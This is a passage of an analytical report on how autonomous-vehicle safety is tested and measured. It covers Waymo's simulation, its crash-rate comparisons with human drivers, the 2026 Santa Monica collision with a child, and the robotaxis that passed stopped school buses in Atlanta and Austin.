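The same problem arises on test drives with a trained operator on board. When the operator takes over to prevent a crash, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts these simulated contacts along with real ones over 6.1 million miles of supervised driving, and acknowledges that the results depend on assumptions about how people respond. The cars rear-ended another vehicle only once, in simulation, after a driver cut in and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. Counting simulated contacts is more honest than leaving them out, because otherwise a careful operator would make bad software look safe. But 6.1 million miles was only enough to compare minor collisions.

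### Staged emergencies

Engineers can also stage an emergency on a test track, where a dummy or a remote-controlled target moves into the car's path at a set moment. The sensors, computing delays, tyres and brakes are real. But the dummy keeps to its programmed path, while a child might stop, turn back or run faster on seeing the car.

Track tests are also few, and the formula for miles applies to them. If a car passes the same test 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 passes in a row, and those passes would cover only one speed, one dummy and one kind of weather.

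Simulation software can run thousands of combinations of when a pedestrian appears, how fast they move and how fast the car is going. To check that the simulation is realistic, engineers repeat some of the cases as staged tests and compare where the car detects the pedestrian and where it stops. A simulation that matches the staged tests on dry asphalt may still be wrong about wet leaves, so the comparison has to include the conditions that matter.

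Each run also needs a pass mark, because in some cases no driver could stop in time. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. Waymo (2023) listed collision-avoidance tests and the crash reconstructions as evidence alongside the company's first million driverless miles. In those miles, its vehicles had two collisions that a human driver would normally have reported to the police.

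### Generated scenes

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can also generate scenes. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can simulate a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, none of which the fleet has probably recorded often enough to be useful.

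Engineers can control the scene by prescribing the car's movements, by rearranging the road, traffic signals and other road users, or by describing a change of weather or time of day in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded in the same place. When a simulator reconstructs a recorded street, its images degrade if the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo reports that the new model's images degrade less because it generates whatever the recording lacks.

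Simulation allows engineers to rerun a recorded event with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The result depends on how the other driver would have responded. The recording doesn't show this, so engineers must specify the response themselves or generate it with a model. If the simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, the rerun will make assertive driving look safer than it is.

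Waymo's announcement demonstrates the model's realism with videos and gives no measurements. Engineers could easily measure part of that realism by taking a street that a Waymo car has driven, giving the model only the camera images, and comparing the lidar readings it generates with the recorded ones. They can't do this for a tornado that no Waymo car has driven through, and such rare events are the main reason for having the model.

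A convincing simulated scene also doesn't ensure that the car behaves well in it. One of Waymo's examples is a flooded street. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods.

Waymo's software has driven billions of miles in simulation, many times the 275 million in the RAND calculation. But that calculation doesn't apply to simulated miles, because it assumes that every mile brings a new chance of encountering whatever can go wrong on a real road. For example, a simulation in which children never run can't test how the software responds to a running child, however many miles it covers.

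### A norm missing from the simulator

Suppose nobody at a company has thought about funeral processions. In a simulation, its automated car detects a gap in a line of slow traffic and merges between the hearse and the family's car. It touches nobody, keeps every RSS distance and breaks none of the traffic rules on the engineers' list, so the software records a pass, perhaps with a better score for saving time. The car also passes a million variations with different weather and speeds.

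If the simulator has no hearse, a model trained on a huge range of videos could add one, but it couldn't determine that merging into the funeral procession was wrong. The simulated mourners won't sound their horns either, unless the simulator has learned that people do. Simulation software counts only the events it has been programmed to count, and nobody has included merging into a funeral procession. The checking tools for the care robot ALMI had the same limit.

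Recordings of human drivers can partly address this problem. If hundreds of people hang back where the automated car merges, comparing their driving with the car's will reveal the difference, even if nobody has stated the rule. Someone must then review the recordings and decide whether the human drivers are following a norm or have a bad habit.

### The record after release

Once the cars are in service, their crash record can show whether the earlier tests missed anything serious. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Mentat's *One serious crash every eight days* reports that the company's figure for serious-injury crashes had risen from 85% to 92% fewer by 170 million miles.

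At 271.3 million miles, it stood at 95%. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes causing injury of any severity per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The difference was largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers.

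Insurance claims provide a second measure, which doesn't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles driven in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with all drivers in the same postal areas, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. These were claims by other people against the car's insurer, so they leave out many crashes that somebody else caused. Waymo says this study is still under peer review. An earlier, peer-reviewed study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

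The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or well-known branding. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

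The results differed by city. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo did best in Phoenix, where its rate was 76% below that of human drivers. The gap was 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% above the human one. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which drivers at the overall human rate would have had about two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. The study is still a preprint.

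### Building a human benchmark

All these percentages depend on an estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same miles. Waymo has to report contacts so slight that most drivers would never call the police about them. In 41% of the reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only more serious outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and builds its human benchmark in several steps.

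To estimate the human crash rate, researchers start with police crash records for each area where Waymo operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two drivers and the miles driven by both cars. The average reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

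The next step is to correct for unreported injury crashes. The American road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so each reported one is counted as 1/0.68, or about 1.47, crashes. Figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted in this way.

The third step adjusts for where the miles are driven. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average is 3. If the robotaxis drive three quarters of their miles in the centre, the fair comparison is the human crash rate for that mix, which is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Waymo makes this calculation for small areas throughout each city.

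Finally, the researchers sort crashes into 11 types and compare each type with its own benchmark. For the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, the main types of injury crash were:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
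| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |
| Involving one vehicle only | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Into the back of another vehicle | 139 | 73 | −48% |

Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of all US operators with a national sample and found a similar imbalance. Among fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

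A car that brakes abruptly could cause such collisions. Jang sees no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones. But being stationary doesn't show how sharply a car had braked, so abrupt braking could still be a cause.

### Whose data and which roads

Waymo chose the outcomes, built the benchmark and supplied the mileage. But federal rules require it to report every injury crash, and it publishes files that let others repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues found a large reduction using their own method, but they also relied on Waymo's mileage because the United States doesn't require operators to report it.

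These studies also relied on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang found that these descriptions influence the reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle. A language model that read the operators' accounts reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them, even though it was told to judge by the points of contact. An independent record of mileage and a standard form for crashes would do more to answer this objection than another study of the same reports.

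According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), safety specialist Phil Koopman warns that dashboards showing totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This criticism does not refute the injury figures, but it limits what they can prove.

The adjustment for place corrects for much of the effect of road choice, at least within the five cities. Time of day is a bigger weakness. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but the benchmark doesn't account for this because nobody has good figures for how far people drive at each hour. The comparison also doesn't cover motorways or snow, so the results can't predict performance in either. Waymo plans to start in Toronto in 2028, according to El Español, and will need new evidence for the winters there.

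The correction for under-reporting by human drivers could also distort the result, since it uses a national estimate of 32% and some cities may differ. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Some critics consider the average driver too low a bar, partly because many people drive old cars without automatic braking. The insurance study addresses the concern about old cars with a separate comparison against drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, in which Waymo still had 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. These figures therefore don't show whether Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

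Empty cars give Waymo another advantage, because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Among the crashes in Jang's sample that were severe enough to compare, somebody was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have also fallen by 82%. The airbag figure is a good reason to believe that most of the improvement is real.

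### Few deaths and many software versions

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about 58 were expected and 3 happened. If that count is right, it is consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

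Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to show a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 American average, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly that deadly would have a 5.2% chance of recording no deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that the fleet was safer. The national average also includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo counts deaths in its category of serious injuries "or worse". A lower death rate is likely, because its cars largely remove causes such as drunk driving and speeding, but this is still an inference from other kinds of crash.

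The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice because studies of automatic emergency braking pooled several versions and even several manufacturers. Recent versions make up more of the total, since the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. But passengers ride with the current version, and a good average across earlier versions doesn't prove that the current one is safe.

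At the current rate, the fleet drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. If an update made the cars as dangerous as the average human driver, there would be a 12% chance of no serious-injury crash over that distance, so counting only those crashes might not reveal the problem. Counting injury crashes of any severity would reveal it, since there would be about 38 instead of the usual 7, but only after about 31 additional injury crashes had happened. Waymo therefore uses its tests and a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough before releasing it, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

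### A low crash rate and a broken rule

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still break the same rule every day. Suppose the software misreads signs that forbid turning right on red at certain hours, and the fleet meets one such sign every 10,000 miles. In 271.3 million miles, it makes about 27,000 illegal turns. If one in a thousand injures somebody, that adds 27 crashes, and the injury rate rises from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles. The reduction compared with human drivers falls from 82% to 80%, a change that would be easy to miss on a chart.

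Illegal turns that cause no crashes don't affect the figures. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which its own car touched nobody, because police data on human drivers omit them. A cyclist who falls while swerving to avoid a turning Waymo car would therefore not be counted.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles rather than overreact to "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, but a video of one car breaking a traffic rule may show what the whole fleet would do in the same situation.

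To find such a fault, an operator or regulator has to divide the number of violations by the number of times the cars encountered the sign, rather than by miles driven. The cars make the illegal turn every time they encounter the sign, which happens once every 10,000 miles.

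## A child struck near a school in Santa Monica, January 2026

A fleet's crash totals can't be used to judge whether a car drove well in a particular incident. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that its car had braked sooner than any person could have. Critics replied that a careful person would have been driving more slowly before she appeared.

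### The street at half past eight

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It draws on video from a school security camera and from the car. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane.

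The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She went round the front and crossed quickly between her vehicle and the one ahead, a large Chevrolet SUV that hid her from the robotaxi. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it struck her near its front right headlight, which means she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The road was dry and it was daylight.

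The road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the scene a little differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation, says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), refers to vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which fits the NTSB's account of a queue. The difference somewhat affects what a driver should have expected, because people often get out of double-parked cars but usually stay inside when queuing at a stop sign, except outside a school at drop-off time.

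Police said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That may affect who was legally at fault, but it does little to make her appearance in the road less foreseeable.

The car struck the child in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) after leaving a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible but doesn't follow from the published figures. If the car braked for the last 3 m, it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph over the previous 9 m by accelerating at 0.7 m/s². Most drivers pull away from a junction faster than that. The car's speed log would show whether it left the slower zone at 15 mph or above.

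### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published five days after the collision, states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph, so if the comparison is right, the difference could have been serious for a child.

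The human in this comparison is a *reference driver model*, a mathematical model of a good driver. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions because many real drivers would have done worse.

The model needs a response time to predict when such a driver would brake, but response time is hard to define on a street. In a laboratory, a researcher can measure the time between a lamp lighting up and a volunteer pressing a pedal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that in traffic there is often no clear moment to start the clock. Engström and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that it start at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. On 24th Street, that might be the first glimpse of a head or a leg between two vehicles, if the driver expected the lane to stay clear. Evidence then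 accumulates as more of the child comes into view and her direction becomes obvious, until the driver brakes.

The response time then depends on the scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver decides to brake once the evidence adds up to 1 unit, and takes another 0.3 s to move a foot to the pedal. If a child bursts out from cover, evidence might arrive at 5 units per second, giving a response time of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 s. If a child wanders towards the road while looking the other way, evidence might arrive at 1 unit per second, and the same driver would take 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 s, so no single fixed reaction time would be right for both cases.

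Engström and colleagues fitted a simple version of the model to human responses in real crashes and near crashes, recorded in SHRP 2, a large American study that put cameras in volunteers' cars. These recordings are better evidence than laboratory experiments because the drivers did not know an emergency was coming. But somebody has to decide when the surprising evidence began in each recording, and moving that moment by 0.2 s changes the response time by the same amount. A good fit to conflicts between cars also wouldn't show that the model is accurate for a child stepping out between two vehicles. Testing that would require recordings of similar events that the researchers had not used to fit the model.

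The peer review covers the model's method, not Waymo's application of it to this collision. According to press coverage quoted by Boing Boing, Waymo released no specific analysis of the crash. Outsiders therefore cannot check the moment from which Waymo counted the reaction time of the model's human driver, or how hard it assumed that driver would brake.

The model also has a narrower purpose than the phrase "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" suggests. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system using a human driver*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, divides crash prevention into staying out of conflicts and responding once a conflict has begun. It uses NIEON to study the second, in reconstructions of fatal collisions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* also acknowledges that "response time" makes little sense when drivers anticipate, for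 instance by slowing down before the car ahead brakes for a red light. A driver who slowed down beside the queue on 24th Street would have acted before there was anything to respond to. Waymo's figure of 14 mph doesn't account for that driver, because the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph.

### The driver in UN Regulation No. 157

International rules have included a simpler reference driver since before NIEON. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorway-type roads, currently at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human could avoid, and the regulation includes two driver models for deciding which collisions those are.

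The first, from Japan, has fixed times. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver:

- notices a risk once the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane
- takes 0.4 s to assess the risk
- takes another 0.75 s before starting to brake
- reaches full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², over the next 0.6 s

Suppose this driver is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) and a car doing 20 m/s starts to cut in, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the driver brakes, by 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and by another 3.9 m at full braking before the two speeds match. If the gap is more than about 21 m when the driver notices the risk, the collision is preventable under the model, and the automated system has to avoid it. If the gap is smaller, the system may be excused.

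Anyone can repeat this calculation by hand, but the modelled driver does nothing for 1.15 s, however obvious the danger is. The regulation's other model, the fuzzy safety model, brakes gently as a gap becomes uncomfortable and harder as it becomes critical. It therefore includes a little anticipation, though only of vehicles already in view.

Neither model was designed for children near schools, since the regulation applies to roads where pedestrians are not allowed. Still, the Japanese driver's timing shows how much the choice of model matters. A car at 17 mph covers 8.7 m in the 1.15 s before this driver brakes. Unless the girl was at least that far ahead when she appeared, the driver would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Waymo could have made its car look even better by choosing a model that reacts more slowly.

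### A quarter of a second or three miles per hour

Waymo's three speeds are enough for a rough reconstruction. As an illustration, assume that the machine and the modelled human both brake at a constant 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from speed v₀ to v₁ takes a distance of

d = (v₀² − v₁²)/(2a)

Slowing from 17 mph (7.60 m/s) to 6 mph takes 3.2 m, and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. The human therefore starts braking 2.0 m closer to the girl, which at 7.60 m/s is a delay of about 0.26 s.

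The delay depends on the assumed braking. If both braked at 6 m/s², it would be 0.35 s. If the human braked at 6 m/s² and the machine at 8 m/s², it would be 0.21 s. In each case, Waymo is claiming an advantage of a fraction of a second over an attentive person, which is believable given the delays researchers report for machines and people.

The same formula gives the speed from which the robotaxi could have stopped. If it had begun to brake at the same spot, it would have stopped short of the girl from any speed below

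√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

The assumed deceleration cancels out of this calculation. Including the distance the car covers before braking slightly raises the highest speed from which it could have stopped in time, because a slower car also travels less far during its response time. So the car was only about 1 mph too fast to stop before reaching the child.

How far away the girl was when the car detected her is not public. If the car took 0.2 s to respond, she was about 4.7 m ahead, and the modelled human took 0.46 s. Keeping that distance fixed gives the following results for other speeds:

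| Speed when the girl appears | Robotaxi | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit at that point | hits at about 21 mph | hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph, the robotaxi's actual speed | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph, the limit 12 m further back | stops about 0.5 m short | hits at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | stops |

Assuming a response time of 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s puts the girl about 7 m ahead and changes the impact speeds in the table by no more than about 2 mph. Every row uses the same distance so that slower drivers get no credit for luck, because a car that had driven more slowly all morning would have been somewhere else when she crossed.

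The second row supports Waymo's case, because the robotaxi's faster reactions made the impact much gentler than a human's would have at the same speed. Critics compare that row with the last one. A person with ordinary reflexes who had slowed to 12 mph would not have hit the child, while the robotaxi hit her despite its better reflexes because it was going 17 mph. An attentive human arriving at about 14 mph would have hit her at roughly the same speed as the robotaxi did, so in this collision, slowing by 3 mph beforehand would have reduced the impact speed about as much as the machine's entire advantage in reaction time.

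### What a careful driver does before anything happens

The leading critic is Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University whose studies of braking on ice also exposed limits in RSS. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he accepts that models such as NIEON are useful but says they leave out a driver's duty to respond to a risky setting. He argues that a child appearing from between stopped vehicles at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver would expect and slow down for. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. This comparison suggests that quick reactions alone don't make a driver safe, but it isn't proof, because age also brings other changes, such as where and when people drive.

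One part of Koopman's criticism, which he wrote before the NTSB published its report, now looks too strong. He contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit until it sees an imminent collision, but the robotaxi was traveling 8 mph below the limit. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the academic William Riggs defends Waymo on similar grounds, pointing out that its cars keep to school-zone limits that many people ignore.

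But the robotaxi may have been travelling at 17 mph because it had just turned a corner, rather than as a precaution. The four vehicles ahead of the girl's would have taken up perhaps 26 m, so the robotaxi had gone only about that far along 24th Street. A car that leaves a turn at 10 mph and accelerates at less than 1 m/s² reaches 17 mph over that distance. The robotaxi might still have been accelerating to 25 mph, or its software might have detected the queue and the children and held the speed at 17. The software should be judged differently in each case, even though the collision would have been the same.

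Waymo can also argue that no reasonable speed would remove the risk. If a child steps out 1 m from the bumper, even a car that responds in 0.2 s and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is going about 6 mph or slower. A rule that excluded every such collision would make cars crawl past every queue in the city. RSS avoids this by requiring the car to allow for a child who may emerge from behind an obstruction, but only one moving no faster than a set speed.

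This is a good argument against requiring the car to avoid every collision, but a weak one against slowing to 12 mph to pass the queue. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph along 30 m of stopped vehicles adds less than 2 s to the trip. At 12 mph, the car could have stopped for this girl, and if a child had stepped out closer to it, it would have hit them at a lower speed. There was also plenty of warning, because this was a school street at drop-off time and the robotaxi had just delivered a passenger to the school. Even a crude rule, such as a lower speed near schools between 8:00 and 8:45, would have applied without the car having to recognise any children.

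Under the British draft principles, a vehicle should anticipate hazards as well as respond to them, which would support the critics here. The speed formula that Graubohm and colleagues derived for parked vans would also support the critics, although it assumes much slower reactions and would have required the car to slow down further.

Koopman also suggests that a careful driver might have taken another route, and that Waymo should perhaps have stayed away from schools altogether. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had already asked the company not to operate at drop-off and pick-up times because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Avoiding the area would certainly have prevented this collision. But the passenger the robotaxi dropped off might then have arrived in the same traffic in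 another car, whose driver may or may not have been careful. Waymo's crash report lists the car as within its operational design domain, so the company had judged its software fit for this street at this hour.

### What would settle it

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Like the critics, the agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school, with young pedestrians about. It is also examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether they keep to speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

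The public copy of Waymo's reply to the agency includes the agency's detailed questions but leaves out the answers. NHTSA wants to know how the company maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. It also asks for video of at least the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the car's speed, its planned path and the movements it predicted for other people. Waymo must describe any related software changes it made in the past three years or may make in the next 120 days.

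The planned path could show whether 17 mph was a choice. If the plan was to reach 25 mph beside the queue, the software was making no allowance for hidden children. If the software had set a lower target because of the school, investigators could ask how it calculated that target and whether it allowed for a child who runs. The software's predictions could also show whether it gave some probability to a child appearing from each gap between the vehicles, which would have been a reason to slow down even with nobody in view.

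Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has asked Waymo to release the video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged, Axios reports. The girl left her vehicle by the far door, but the Waymo car's roof sensors may have detected the top of her head over the bonnet, or its cameras may have shown other children getting out of the queued vehicles. If so, the surprising evidence began earlier than Waymo's account implies, and both the machine and the modelled human had longer to respond.

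Researchers could learn how careful people drive on that street by measuring how fast attentive drivers pass the school at drop-off time when vehicles are queuing on the other side. Video from one morning isn't enough to show this. If those drivers typically slow to 12 mph, the robotaxi was less careful than they are, despite its better reactions. If they pass at 20 mph, it was more careful than the human standard requires, and requiring 12 mph would be a stricter standard. Speeds from the rest of the fleet would show whether this car's behaviour was typical. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has driven through a school zone.

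Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has published a conclusion from its investigation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. When NHTSA began another inquiry into Waymo on 9 November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no result.

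## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, 2025–2026

The Santa Monica investigations concern how slowly a car should pass a queue outside a school, and no law gives a specific speed for that. The duty to stop for a school bus is much clearer. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and every state requires drivers to stop and wait. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule in Atlanta and Austin from the autumn of 2025. Most of the incidents that federal investigators have identified happened after Waymo said it had repaired the software.

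### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, approached the right side of a stopped school bus, and stopped. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal inquiry on 17 October, reports that the car then steered right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove down the road past its whole left side. On the way it passed the crossing arm, a bar at the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and then the stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of the manoeuvre. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

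Waymo replied that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* The company also said it had already improved how its cars stop for school buses and would make more changes in its next release.

Austin's school district could check for illegal passes because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November 2025 the district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. The district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one in which a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed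 in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

In the letter, the district also complained that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place, and concluded that the updates were not working. But Waymo only began installing its main fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, while the latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The cars involved may still have had the old software. If so, both Waymo's assurance and the district's conclusion about the fix were premature.

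The next violation, on 1 December, provided better evidence. A Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo announced a recall four days later and filed it on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and they already had the new software, so the filing did not change how they drove, but it recorded the company's explanation and a repair that the regulator could later check.

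### A courtesy that overrode the law

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars are programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With this release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

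Waymo's cars had made way for buses before the release without causing this problem. When Waymo's engineers changed the predictions, they also changed how often a rule in another component took effect. Whatever tests the release went through did not catch this. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events, after the Atlanta video had been on television.

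In a rulebook like nuTonomy's, the mistake would be ranking "do not block a bus" above "stay stopped for a bus". The fix reverses the order whenever a school bus has its signals on. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman questions whether the two rules could ever conflict. He points out that a loading bus does not move until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so the car has no reason to move out of its way.

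He also argues that the explanation does not match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. Waymo's explanation does not easily fit cars that never slowed down, though it can fit some of the other cases. In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 mph and then went on without having stopped.

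Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations. The other seven may have had a different cause, or Waymo may not have connected them with this fault. Waymo had given a different explanation for Atlanta, that the car could not see the signals. The repaired software also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe, so the company was probably dealing with more than one fault.

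### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December the district offered Waymo its parking lot and buses for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The tests lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff did everything Waymo asked. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the tests.

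In a statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Such data can help a car recognise the signals on buses of different makes. But according to the recall, the problem was a misjudgement about whether the car was blocking a bus, which would rarely occur in an empty parking lot. To reproduce that error, engineers would need traffic, several lanes and perhaps a second bus waiting behind the car. They could also replay the recorded violations in simulation with the new software and check whether the car remains stopped.

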